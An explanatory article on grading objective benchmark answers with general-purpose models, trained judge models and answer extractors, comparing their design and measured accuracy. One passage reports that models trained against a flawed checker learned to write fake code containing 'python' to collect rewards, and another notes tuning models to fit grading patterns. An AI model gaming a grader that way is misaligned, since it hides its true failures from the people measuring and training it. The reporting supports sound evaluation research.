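# General-purpose language models and dedicated judge models as graders of objective answers

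## What grading an objective answer involves

The standard way to measure how often a language model's answers are right is to give it a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions, and mark its answers. Many benchmark questions are objective, meaning that each has one definite right answer. They include multiple-choice items, maths problems, short-answer questions that ask for a name or a date, and classification tasks such as deciding whether a product review is positive or negative. Because a benchmark can hold thousands of questions and testers rerun it for every new model, a program usually marks the answers, and that program is often another language model.

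Research groups have trained dedicated judge models to assess what other models write. In published comparisons, however, general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, given only grading instructions in a prompt, have usually graded objective answers better. The reason depends largely on what grading an objective answer involves.

### Extraction and equivalence

A grader of objective answers receives the question, the response that some model gave, and a reference answer, which is the answer the benchmark's makers hold to be right. It returns 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write this function, E, as two steps, one inside the other:

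E(q, r, a_ref) = ψ(ε(q, r), a_ref)

Here q is the question, r the response and a_ref the reference answer. The inner function ε extracts the answer from the response. A response may run to several pages and contain many possible answers, so ε scores each candidate on how well it suits the question and picks the highest-scoring one. The outer function ψ decides whether the extracted answer is equivalent to the reference, even if the two look different. For mathematical expressions, ψ repairs small syntax errors, simplifies the algebra, reconciles the units and then checks whether the two expressions are identical. For ordinary language, it compares their similarity in meaning with a threshold.

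The formula defines the grader's task but not its method. A language model grader usually reads all three texts together and writes a verdict, with no separate extraction step to inspect.

"Correct" in this definition means "agrees with the reference", and references can be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic checking, cites wrong reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval, a coding benchmark. Someone also has to decide what counts as giving the right answer. *StudyBench* (2026), which includes physics and astronomy problems, instructs its grading model to pass a matching final answer even if the reasoning was imperfect. Chen and colleagues told their human annotators to fail an irrelevant response that happens to contain the right answer. When a response to a multiple-choice question gave the wrong letter with the right option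 text, their annotators judged it by the text.

### One response, step by step

Chen and colleagues illustrate equivalent answers with a problem about two right triangles. One has sides 3, 4 and 5 and smallest angle α, and the other has sides 7, 24 and 25 and smallest angle β, with both angles in radians. The task is to express β in terms of α, and the reference answer is π/2 − 2α.

Suppose a model misreads a problem, adds up the sides of the smaller triangle and writes "the answer is 12". A few lines later it corrects itself and solves for an angle, as the problem requires. It works out that tan α = 3/4, so tan 2α = 24/7. Since tan β = 7/24 is the reciprocal of 24/7, the angles 2α and β must add up to a right angle. The response ends "so β = 0.5π − 2α".

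This response is correct, but a grader must first identify the final expression as its answer, rather than 12, 3/4, 24/7 or 7/24. Under xVerify's annotation rules, when a response gives one answer and then derives another, the later one counts. The grader can also rule out 12 because the question asks for an expression in α. The grader must then check that the final expression is equivalent to the reference answer, which here only requires knowing that half of π is 0.5π.

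Simple text-matching rules go wrong at both steps. A rule that takes whatever follows "the answer is" extracts 12, and one that takes the last number in the response extracts the 2 from 2α. Even a rule that captures the whole final expression fails if it compares characters, because "0.5π" and "π/2" are different strings. A more capable tool parses both expressions as algebra and tests whether their difference is zero. It would accept the answer, provided its parser handles the Greek letters and reads "2α" as multiplication.

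A language model grading an answer has to follow the argument far enough to find its conclusion, recognise what kind of answer the question asks for, and read different notations for the same quantity. Because it has the reference answer, it does not have to solve the problem, and so does not need to know the double-angle formula, for example. Some equivalences demand more of the grader. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle in a geometry problem, and of "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

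### Rule-based matching

Rule-based graders were the usual tool for this work before people began using language models for part of it, and they remain common. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes how these graders extract a piece of the response, normalise it (strip spaces, unify notation), and compare it with the reference. They often use regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, to extract the piece. They need little computation, and anyone can read their rules.

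Graders can fail for mundane reasons. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes such failures in the grader that produced the maths scores on a public ranking the platform maintained. The grader required every response to end with one fixed sentence. When a model instead put its answer in a box, the usual convention in mathematical typesetting, the grader failed to extract the answer. Even when extraction succeeded, it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different.

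Math-Verify, the replacement, also has weaknesses. Xin rewrote correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and fed them to four rule-based graders, so every rejection was an error. The graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and one of the two Math-Verify configurations tested had the lowest rate. In Math-Verify's default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop after an expression could cause a rejection. Another tool accepted some wrong answers, such as 10,001 for 10,000, because it tolerated a relative difference of one part in ten thousand. These percentages are not error rates on a real benchmark, since models do not produce Xin's rewrites in equal proportions.

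In current practice, the grading method depends on the type of answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis still uses regular expressions for multiple-choice benchmarks, where the answer is a single letter, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It uses a language model, which it calls an equality checker, to grade the open answers of HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions.

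### Why scoring an essay is a different job

Judging how helpful an essay on city traffic is differs from grading the triangle problem, because the essay has no final answer to extract and no reference answer to match. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) survey how language models make such assessments in *From Generation to Judgment*. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one text and typically gives it a score, such as 7 out of 10. In pairwise comparison, it sees two texts and picks the better one. Developers often add a rubric, a written description of what each score means.

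A rubric reduces the scope for reasonable disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that raters can reasonably differ over whether a text's length makes it more or less helpful, so more than one rating can be correct. Two readers who give the traffic essay a 6 and an 8 may both be right, but if one grader accepts 0.5π − 2α and another rejects it, one of them has made a mistake.

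The output differs as well. A preference between two answers does not show whether either is right, because both may be wrong. A score shows whether an answer is right only once someone chooses a cut-off at or above which answers count as correct.

### Three kinds of grader

A general-purpose model is a language model trained to follow instructions of every kind. It becomes a grader when its prompt contains the question, the response, the reference and a request for a verdict. GPT-4o, released in 2024, fills this role in most of the comparisons. Artificial Analysis (2026) used it to grade Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, until August 2026, when it switched to the newer GPT-5.6 Luna.

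Developers make a dedicated judge model by fine-tuning a general model, called its base model. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, here examples of comparing or scoring answers, mostly open-ended ones. The five families at issue are PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J, Prometheus and CompassJudger. Chen and colleagues argue that such models suit qualities like helpfulness and relevance, and that using a cut-off to turn their scores into verdicts is unreliable because the models weren't trained for it. The argument is plausible, but it comes from a team with a competing product and needs evidence of its own.

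xVerify is an answer verifier, a model fine-tuned only to check whether an answer matches a reference. Another is *CompassVerifier* (2025), which is distinct from the similarly named judge model CompassJudger. CompassVerifier's grading rules allow no partial credit, so an answer that gets only some parts of a multi-part question right is marked incorrect.

### Measuring a grader

Researchers evaluate a grader by comparing its verdicts with labels from people. For example, a test might contain 100 responses, of which 20 are correct and 80 are wrong.

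| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response is correct | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Response is wrong | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with the human label, (12 + 76) / 100, or 88%. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, 12 of 16, or 75%. Recall is the share of correct responses that the grader accepts, 12 of 20, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower of the two. Here F1 is about 67%.

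Precision and recall can lie far apart. Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based graders on maths responses and found precision above 99% but an average recall of 86%. Almost everything the rules accepted was correct, and they threw out about one correct answer in seven. (The labels came from GPT-4o, whose verdicts the team checked against human ones on 1,000 examples and found in close agreement.)

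The 88% accuracy in the table is only eight points above what a constant grader, which gives every response the same verdict, could achieve. One that always says "incorrect" would be right about all 80 wrong responses and so reach 80% accuracy without reading anything. If 95 of the 100 responses were wrong, it would reach 95%. Its F1 would be 0 in both cases, because it never accepts a correct response. Real graders can come close to this. On one set of maths problems in the test by Chen and colleagues, the judge model Auto-J-13B had an accuracy of 76.54% and an F1 of 9.86%.

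F1 can also mislead. A grader that marks every response correct has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share p of responses that are correct, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). That is only 33% in the invented test, but 82% where 70% of the responses are correct. Neither accuracy nor F1 therefore means much without the share of correct responses in the test.

### What depends on the verdicts

A benchmark score is a count of a grader's verdicts, so grading errors directly affect it. When Hugging Face regraded all 3,751 models on its ranking with Math-Verify, maths scores rose by 4.66 points on average, but the rise was very uneven. Qwen models' scores more than doubled and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, largely because the old grader could not parse their boxed answers, and the top 20 in maths changed completely. Replacing one capable grader model with another seems to matter less.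 After Artificial Analysis changed graders on three benchmarks in August 2026, most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point, and the largest gain was 2.7 points. However, the index averages many tests, and one benchmark changed version in the same update, so the new graders could have had a larger effect on any single test.

The same verdicts also guide training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common method for improving a model's reasoning, the model writes several responses to each question and a grader gives each a 1 or a 0. Training then makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. If every response gets a 0, none is above the average and the model learns nothing from that question, so wrongly rejecting correct responses can waste questions. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models re-read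 some 226,000 maths responses that a rule-based grader had rejected, and both models found 38.5% of them correct. At times in their training runs, the rule-based grader found no correct response for 50% of the questions, while the language models found none for 35%.

Accepting wrong answers can damage training more than rejecting correct ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic, where a program can check every answer exactly, and deliberately added errors to the checker. When it rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up nearly as good as those trained with an accurate checker. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", the models learned to write fake code with arbitrary results, and their true success rate fell to almost zero. The checker's initial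 error rate did not predict the outcome. Training could collapse even when wrong acceptances were very rare at first, because the model learned to produce the responses that triggered them.

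## How the five judge families were trained

By 2023 many research groups were using GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to score open-ended answers. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) estimated that scoring four models, each in four sizes, on 1,000 test items could cost over $2,000. They also objected that OpenAI could change the model at any time, which makes results hard to reproduce. A smaller open model that a laboratory could run itself would avoid both problems, and all five judge families are attempts to build one.

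None of the five judge families was built to mark answers against a key. In *CompassJudger-1*, Cao, Lam and colleagues (2024) describe rule-based matching as the method for questions with definite answers, and aim their judge at questions that have none. The families still differ in ways that affect how well they could mark answers against a key. For example, only some were shown reference answers in training and learned to use them. Later papers disagree about who labelled some of the training data, but the original papers settle most of these disagreements.

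### PandaLM: a choice between two answers

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) built PandaLM, the earliest of the five, for the narrow purpose of finding the best settings for fine-tuning a language model. This meant comparing answers from many versions of the same model. They built their judge on the 7-billion-parameter (7B) version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta. A larger PandaLM judge uses the 70B version of LLaMA 2.

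The training questions came from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. Five models, each with about 7B parameters, wrote answers, and GPT-3.5 compared them in pairs. Wang and colleagues discarded a comparison if GPT-3.5 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, leaving 300,000 comparisons. They also cut off every training input at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so a question and both answers had to fit into roughly 750 English words.

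PandaLM's prompt contains an instruction, any accompanying input, and two responses. The model writes "1", "2" or "Tie", then a short reason, then a reference answer. In one training example, the task is to give an example of qualitative data, and the two responses are customer feedback and a customer review. The target output is "Tie", followed by the reason that both are correct and similar, and then an interview transcript as the reference answer.

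This prompt has no place for an external reference answer. PandaLM writes its own reference answer, but only after giving its verdict, so that answer cannot inform the verdict. Training on the extra text did help. A 7B version trained only on verdicts reached 47.25% accuracy on the team's test, compared with 59.26% for the full version. A grader that always chose the second response would also have scored 47.25%.

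Three hired annotators labelled each pair in that test, whereas GPT-3.5 had labelled the training data. The team dropped pairs on which the annotators strongly disagreed, leaving 999 of about 2,500. PandaLM-7B's accuracy was 59.26%, below GPT-3.5's 62.96% and GPT-4's 66.47%. PandaLM-70B reached 66.87%, and Wang and colleagues say that it surpasses GPT-4, but its lead is four comparisons out of 999. Its reported lead in F1 is larger, 69.2% against 61.8%, but the two figures were probably averaged over the three verdicts in different ways. PandaLM-70B's recall equals its accuracy, which happens when each verdict is weighted by its frequency, while GPT-4's recall differs from its accuracy.

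### JudgeLM: two scores out of ten

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) used a stronger teacher and a finer scoring scale. They fine-tuned Vicuna, a chat model derived from LLaMA, in sizes of 7B, 13B and 33B, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. They collected 105,000 tasks from public instruction sets and answers from 11 open models, then had GPT-4 score a random pair of answers to each task. They trained on 100,000 of these tasks, using GPT-4's scores as labels, and kept 5,000 for validation. To check GPT-4's labels, they judged the validation pairs themselves without seeing its verdicts.

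JudgeLM's prompt tells it to rate the "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details" of two answers on a scale of 1 to 10. It writes the two scores on the first line and an explanation below. The answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores are a tie. In one example, the question is how many albums a band that released two would have produced if it had released two more. The first answer is "4", and the second breaks off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". JudgeLM gives the first answer 10 and the second 1.

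Putting the numbers first lets a user stop the model before it writes the explanation, so the 7B version can judge 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight graphics processors. However, the model then decides without any written reasoning. Zhu and colleagues tried the reverse order on a small training run and found almost the same agreement with GPT-4 (75.5% against 75.9%), but their questions were mostly open-ended, and written reasoning could matter more for a maths answer.

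JudgeLM can work with or without a reference answer. GPT-4 judged every task both ways, and the training mixes the two kinds of judgment because versions trained on only one did worse on the other. The reference can reverse a verdict, as in Zhu and colleagues' example of a riddle about how many birds remain on a tree after somebody shoots one of five. If the reference answer is that four birds remain, "four" scores 10 and "none" scores 1. If the reference answer is that the rest flew away, "four" scores 3 and "none" scores 10. In the second case, JudgeLM's explanation repeats the argument for four birds but then defers to the reference, as a grader of objective answers needs to do.

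JudgeLM-33B agreed with the GPT-4 labels on 89.0% of validation pairs without a reference and 89.3% with one. The reference helped the 7B version more, raising its agreement from 81.1% to 84.1%. (The paper's headline figure of over 90% comes from a 33B version trained without the extra techniques.) These figures mostly measure how closely JudgeLM matches its teacher, GPT-4, so PandaLM's human-labelled test is better evidence of its quality. JudgeLM-33B agreed with people on 75.2% of pairs in that test, compared with the 66.5% that Wang and colleagues had reported for GPT-4, which shows that a dedicated judge can outperform its teacher on the task it was trained for.

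### Grading a single answer with JudgeLM

JudgeLM learned to score pairs, but a benchmark usually needs a verdict on one answer. Zhu and colleagues adapted the template in three steps:

1. They put the reference answer where the first assistant's answer normally goes.
2. They put the answer to be graded in the second place.
3. They begin the model's reply for it with the number 10, which gives the reference full marks.

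JudgeLM continues a judgment in which the first answer has already received a perfect score, and the next number it generates is the score of the answer under test. The prompt does not identify the first answer as a reference.

The published example asks for the target audience of the sentence "Take a break from work and enjoy a bowl of ice cream." The reference describes people who are working and might enjoy a sweet treat. JudgeLM gives a 7 to the answer "adults who are currently in the workforce". According to its explanation, the answer identified the audience correctly but lost marks for being less detailed than the reference. That is reasonable for an open-ended question, but on an objective question it means that a correct but brief answer can fall below the cut-off.

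Zhu and colleagues present this method as an extension of JudgeLM's abilities and say that it underlies their test on MM-Vet, a benchmark of questions about images with reference answers. People marked answers as completely correct, partly correct or wrong, and JudgeLM-33B agreed with them on 91.7%. GPT-4 agreed on 86.7% with no worked examples in its prompt and on 95.6% with seven. JudgeLM had to judge whether the answer and the reference matched in meaning. In one case the reference was "harley", and JudgeLM gave 8 to an answer that named a Harley-Davidson and 2 to "bicycle". The result is encouraging for judge models, although all the graded answers came from a single model.

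### Auto-J: a critique with a rating

Auto-J was trained on far fewer examples. In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 13B chat version of LLaMA 2 on 3,436 pairwise comparisons and 960 ratings of single answers, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. They sorted the questions into 58 types of task, such as summarising a post or writing a recipe, and wrote criteria for each type.

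The answer pairs used to train Auto-J came from public datasets in which people had already recorded which answer they preferred. GPT-4 compared each pair again under the written criteria and explained its choice. Li and colleagues discarded any GPT-4 judgment that contradicted the human label and trained Auto-J on the remaining judgments and explanations.

The single-answer ratings had no such human check. GPT-4 wrote two critiques of each answer, one with the criteria and one without, then merged them and added a rating from 1 to 10. The critique instructions limited it to shortcomings, which may be why the ratings are low. Only 34 of the 960 answers received 7 or more, and only three received a 10.

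Auto-J has one prompt for comparing two responses and another for rating a single response, and neither has a place for a reference answer. For a comparison, it lists the key factors that distinguish the two responses and ends with a sentence such as "So, the final decision is Response 2". For a single response, it writes a critique and then the word "Rating" with a number in double square brackets.

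One published Auto-J critique evaluates a response about grilling salmon. The response recommends medium-high heat, oil and seasoning, and cooking for five to seven minutes on the skin side and three to four on the other. The critique lists missing cooking times as a flaw, but then quotes the times from the response. Its other criticisms are that the response doesn't ask about the user's grill or cite credible sources. It gives a rating of 5 without identifying any of the advice as wrong.

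A judge can rank models well even when its ratings are low. When Li and colleagues had Auto-J rate 53 open models on AlpacaEval, a public set of instructions, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with GPT-4's. The best model averaged 5.69 out of 10 and the worst 4.29, so a user who assumed that a good answer must score at least 7 would misread the ratings.

In the team's main test, of 1,392 comparisons, a judge saw each pair of answers in both orders and had to match the human label both times. Auto-J did so in 55.0% of comparisons, GPT-4 in 62.3% and ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, in 42.7%. Auto-J did worst on exam questions, including maths, where it scored 38.9%, compared with 51.4% for GPT-4 and 40.3% for ChatGPT. According to the paper's text, Auto-J beat every model except GPT-4 in every group, but the paper's table shows ChatGPT ahead of it on exam questions. That group had only 72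 comparisons, so ChatGPT led Auto-J by one comparison and GPT-4 led it by nine.

### Prometheus: a score against a rubric

For Prometheus, Kim and colleagues reversed the usual order of labelling by giving GPT-4 a score and having it write a response to fit. They wrote 50 rubrics themselves and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000, then write 20 instructions for each rubric. For every instruction, GPT-4 wrote five responses, one meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5, along with matching feedback. The quality of the labels therefore depends on how well GPT-4 could write answers that were flawed to the right degree.

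This procedure produced 100,000 examples, with 20,000 at each score. Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus by fine-tuning the 7B and 13B chat versions of LLaMA 2 on these examples.

Prometheus takes as input an instruction, a response, a rubric and a reference answer that would earn a 5. It writes its feedback first and then, after a marker, the score, so the feedback can work as a chain of thought, as it can in Auto-J.

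Kim and colleagues mention a rubric for judging whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss. In an invented example, the instruction is to ask a manager for Friday off, and the response reads "hey, skipping Friday, ok?" On the rubric, a 1 means unsuitable for work and a 5 means ready to send. The reference answer is a polite two-sentence request. Prometheus might write that the message is clear but much too casual, and give it a 2.

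With the reference answer, Prometheus does not have to carry out the instruction itself, but the reference is only one of many possible excellent answers. Another polite request could share almost no words with it and still deserve a 5.

In the main human test, which covered 45 rubrics, Prometheus's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with people's scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with a maximum of 1. A judge that always gave one point less than people did would still get a 1. The result is strong evidence that Prometheus can follow a rubric, but it does not show which score should count as correct.

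The first Prometheus scored one answer at a time. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) added pairwise comparison and reports the highest agreement with people and commercial models among the open judges tested on eight benchmarks. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, Zhu and colleagues report 72.5 for the 7B version of Prometheus 2 and 75.3 for the 8×7B version, compared with 78.5 for their own JudgeLM-7B.

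### CompassJudger-1: many formats in one model

Cao and colleagues, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, thought earlier judges were too tied to the formats of their training data, so they combined many kinds of data, including the other teams'. The pool for CompassJudger-1 held about two million candidate examples, including 287,000 from PandaLM, 100,000 from JudgeLM and 9,000 from Auto-J. Some of the older judgments came from models such as ChatGPT, so the team had a newer model, Qwen2.5-72B, judge those tasks again. PandaLM's labels fit this description, since they came from GPT-3.5.

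The final training set had about 900,000 entries, including ordinary instruction data meant to preserve general abilities. The judges are built on Qwen2.5 models and range from 1.5B to 32B parameters.

Much of the pool recorded which of two answers was better but not why. The team generated critiques for this data, especially for reasoning and maths, and found that the data worked best as 50% to 70% of the mix. When its share rose from 66% to 83%, the 7B judge still chose well between two answers on RewardBench, but its score fell from 69.7% to 43.8% on JudgerBench, the team's own test, which also requires judgments in set formats.

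CompassJudger-1 has no single native format. A user can prompt it for a score, a critique, a bare "A" or "B", or a choice on a five-step scale where "A++" means the first answer is much better. The user can also include a reference answer in the prompt.

The 32B version scored 72.7% on JudgerBench and GPT-4o scored 81.8%, but half of that average measures agreement with GPT-4o itself, so GPT-4o automatically gets 100% on it. On the half that uses human votes, the scores were much closer, at 61.3% and 63.6%. On RewardBench, the 32B judge scored 85.4% overall and GPT-4o 86.7%, but on the reasoning questions the 14B judge scored 92.5% and GPT-4o 86.6%. This family evidently still compares reasoned answers well after specialised training. Its successor, *CompassJudger-2* (2025), adds rewards for verdicts that a program can verify.

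### How much practice the judges had in checking correctness

Every family's training included some grading of questions that have right answers, but not much. Wang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to consider correctness along with qualities such as clarity and conciseness, and left tests on maths and code for later. In JudgeLM's validation set, 250 of the 5,000 questions are about maths, and the training set covers the same categories. Auto-J's training data includes 241 comparisons and 58 single ratings of maths or exam questions, about 7% of the total. For Prometheus, correctness matters when the rubric includes it. CompassJudger-1's candidate pool included two collections of maths preferences, one of which also covers code. Together they held 87,000 pairs, about 4% of the pool, and other collections may have contained more such pairs.

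Even these examples seldom match the exact task, because many of them only compare two answers. Auto-J's labelling instructions for comparisons allow a tie when both responses are good or both are bad, so two correct solutions could get the same label as two incorrect ones.

| Family | Base model | Training examples | Source of labels | Usual output | Reference answer in the input | Practice with correctness |
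|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 2 70B | 300,000 | GPT-3.5 | 1, 2 or Tie | No | One criterion among several |
| JudgeLM | Vicuna 7B, 13B, 33B | 100,000 | GPT-4 | Two scores from 1 to 10 | Optional | About 5% maths, judging by the validation set |
| Auto-J | LLaMA 2 chat 13B | 4,396 | GPT-4; human labels filter the comparisons | A choice, or a critique and a rating from 1 to 10 | No | About 7% maths and exam questions |
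| Prometheus 1 | LLaMA 2 chat 7B, 13B | 100,000 | GPT-4 | Feedback and a score from 1 to 5 | Yes | Depends on the rubric |
| CompassJudger-1 | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 32B | About 900,000 | Mixed; Qwen2.5-72B redid older judgments | Whatever the prompt requests | If the prompt includes one | Maths sets make up about 4% of the candidate pool |

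## The 2024 test of PandaLM and JudgeLM against GPT-4

Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of dedicated judge models on objective questions in *xFinder*, a paper mainly about a small model they had built to find the final answer in a longer response. They compared their own model with its rivals PandaLM, JudgeLM and GPT-4. They first posted the paper in May 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

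Yu and colleagues mainly criticized the regular expressions that most testing software used to extract answers. They objected that these expressions make extraction errors, and that developers can tune a model to phrase its answers to match the patterns, which raises its score without making it right more often. They also doubted that fine-tuned judge models would cope with unfamiliar material or grade it fairly.

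### The responses and the prompt

The test used 4,482 human-labelled responses that eight language models wrote to questions from 11 tasks. These responses form the generalization set of the Key Answer Finder (KAF) dataset, which the team built to train and test xFinder. This set tests how well xFinder works beyond its training data.

The questions are of four types, and the Yu and colleagues project page has an example of each:

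- **Lettered options.** The model reads about a man playing guitar on a stage and chooses which of four continuations, A to D, fits best.
- **Short text.** The model chooses among options that have no letters, such as five places to go for a grape.
- **Classification labels.** The model sorts the question "How tall is the Sears Building?" into one of six categories, which include Location and Number.
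- **Maths.** Mike earns $69, spends $24 on mower blades and wants to know how many $5 games the rest will buy.

In the first three types, the answer comes from a short fixed list, so a grader has to identify which item the response gives but rarely has to judge whether two answers are equivalent.

Every judge received the same prompt and the reference answer, and had to reply "correct" or "incorrect". This is an ordinary request for GPT-4, but PandaLM and JudgeLM had been trained to judge answers in pairs. Zhu and colleagues had published a method for grading a single answer with JudgeLM, but the shared prompt did not use it. The results for PandaLM and JudgeLM therefore reflect how they handle an unfamiliar instruction as well as how well they recognise a correct answer.

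### Overall results

| Grader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 51.9% |
| JudgeLM, 7B to 33B | 75.6% to 78.7%, depending on size |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% |
| LM Eval Harness (matching rules) | 85.9% |
| GPT-4 with chain of thought | 88.4% |
| OpenCompass (matching rules) | 88.7%, on two question types only |
| xFinder | about 97.6% |

PandaLM was almost no use as a grader in this test. On a yes-or-no task, either a grader that always answers yes or one that always answers no must be right at least half the time. PandaLM beat the better of these two by at most 1.9 points, whatever the share of correct responses in the set. The poor result probably reflects the prompt more than PandaLM's grasp of the questions, since the model had never produced this kind of verdict in training.

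JudgeLM did much better, although the format was unfamiliar to it too. Its best version still scored 5.5 points below plain GPT-4. With 4,482 responses, chance alone would move a score like GPT-4's by only about one point either way, so the gap is real for this set of responses. The cause is less clear, because JudgeLM started from Vicuna, a much weaker model than GPT-4. The comparison didn't test Vicuna itself with the same prompt, so it can't show whether judge training helped or hurt.

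GPT-4's accuracy rose by 4.2 points when it wrote out its reasoning before judging, which removed about a quarter of its errors. JudgeLM scores before it explains, so it does not get this benefit.

### Where GPT-4 lost

On classification labels, JudgeLM-7B was right 80.6% of the time and GPT-4 72.9%. This is the clearest exception to the general pattern. The matching rules of LM Eval Harness, a widely used open-source testing framework, were more accurate than either, at 97.5%.

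Yu and colleagues do not break down GPT-4's errors on labels, so any explanation is partly a guess. But rules that match a fixed pattern graded 97.5% of these responses correctly, so most of the responses must have stated their label plainly. GPT-4 is therefore very unlikely to have failed because the labels were hard to find.

The form of the questions may have confused GPT-4. The task is to name the category of a question, but an example such as "How tall is the Sears Building?" also looks like a request for a height. A grader that misreads the task could reject "Number" as a non-answer. GPT-4 may also have judged for itself which label fits, when the task required it to accept the reference answer. JudgeLM was trained to defer to reference answers, which might have helped it here. But that training should have helped on the other question types too, and JudgeLM was still behind GPT-4 overall.

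The rules also did well on answers other than labels. LM Eval Harness beat plain GPT-4 by 1.7 points over the whole set. OpenCompass, another testing framework, reached 88.7% on lettered options and maths, the two types its rules cover. That figure can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 84.2%, because it excludes labels, the type on which GPT-4 did worst. Even so, anyone grading these responses in 2024 had little reason to replace a good set of rules with GPT-4, and even less reason to replace it with JudgeLM.

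The result depends on how plainly the responses state their answers. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, reports a similar check on newer models. Three models answered 100 examples from each of four benchmarks, with an instruction to finish with "the answer is X" so that the rules could work reliably. A person then marked all 1,200 answers, and the paper measures how closely the rules and a language model judge each matched those marks. Based on the results, the paper uses the judge for its own evaluations.

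### Training a model only to extract

xFinder divides the work differently from a judge model. Yu and colleagues trained a language model for extraction alone (ε in the earlier notation) and left the equivalence check (ψ) to a simple comparison.

The extractor receives the question, the response, the type of question and the range of possible answers. In the project page's demonstration, the question is "What is the capital of France?", the response is "The capital of France is Paris." and the range is Paris, Lyon and Marseille. xFinder returns "Paris", which matches the reference, so the program marks the response correct.

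The extractor does not need the reference answer. This removes one possible source of error, since a grader given the right answer may read it into a response that never settled on it. The extractor can also report that a response contains no answer to extract. In the grape example, the response repeats the whole list ("The answer is winery / fruit stand / field / kitchen / food"), so the correct output is "[No valid answer]".

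The six versions of xFinder were all fine-tuned from general models such as Qwen1.5, Gemma and Llama 3. In the generalization tests, the smallest version, with 0.5 billion parameters, extracted 93.42% of answers correctly, compared with 74.38% for the best rule-based framework and 69.6% for GPT-4 when prompted to extract answers.

This design suits questions whose answers come from a list, because an extracted answer such as "B" or "Location" needs no further interpretation. Maths is harder because the range is only a general description (a number, a set, an expression and so on). A simple match works for Mike's 9 games but would reject 0.5π when the reference is π/2. xFinder's high accuracy therefore shows how well good extraction can work on questions that require little of ψ.

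### Right verdicts from wrong extractions

GPT-4 extracted the right answer from 69.6% of responses but gave the right verdict on 84.2%. So for at least 14.6% of responses, nearly half of those where its extraction failed, it gave the right verdict even though its extraction was wrong when the team asked for one.

In the grape question, for example, suppose the reference is "fruit stand" and a grader wrongly extracts "winery" from the response that lists every option. The grader marks the response incorrect because the two do not match. The verdict is right, because a response that chooses nothing has not answered the question, but the grader reached it by misreading the response. If the reference had been "winery", the same mistake would have led the grader to accept the response.

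A grader that extracts an answer and then matches it against the reference can reach the right verdict from a mistaken extraction only when the response is wrong. If the response is correct, its final answer equals the reference, so any other extraction fails to match and the grader rejects a correct response. If the response is wrong, the grader still rejects it unless the mistaken extraction happens to match the reference.

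Such a grader's accuracy therefore depends on how often the tested models are correct. Suppose an extractor misreads 10 of every 100 responses at random and never produces the reference answer by accident. A wrong response is still marked wrong when misread, so only misreadings of correct responses cause grading errors. If 50 of the 100 responses are correct, about 5 of the misreadings fall on them, and the grader's accuracy is about 95%. If 90 are correct, about 9 do, and the same grader's accuracy drops to about 91%.

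GPT-4 as a judge had another advantage, because it did not have to extract an answer. It only had to decide whether the response arrived at the reference answer, which can be easier than stating what the response's answer is. Some of its failed extractions may also have been formatting errors, such as returning a whole option where the label called for one letter. So 69.6% probably understates how well GPT-4 interpreted the responses, while an extract-and-match grader can reach a high verdict accuracy even if it misreads many responses.

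Yu and colleagues report that extraction was also more efficient than using judge models. The smallest xFinder is a fourteenth the size of PandaLM-7B or JudgeLM-7B and has to write only the answer. GPT-4 users pay by the token, so the reasoning that improved its verdicts also increased the cost.

### How much weight the test can bear

Yu and colleagues designed the dataset, defined what counted as the right extraction and trained xFinder on other parts of the same collection. The judges had no such training, so xFinder's lead of about nine points over GPT-4 with chain of thought partly reflects its familiarity with the task. The comparison between JudgeLM and GPT-4 is less affected by this problem because the team built neither model, though the shared prompt favoured GPT-4.

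Outside opinion of xFinder has been mixed. OpenCompass, whose rules xFinder had outperformed, added it to its software in September 2024. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) were more critical in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*. They studied the grading of multiple-choice questions and ran xFinder on adversarial question sets, which are built to expose errors. They agreed that traditional methods often underestimate models, but found that language model extractors also make systematic errors. They also found that strict rules about answer format make extraction easier but worsen the model's reasoning.

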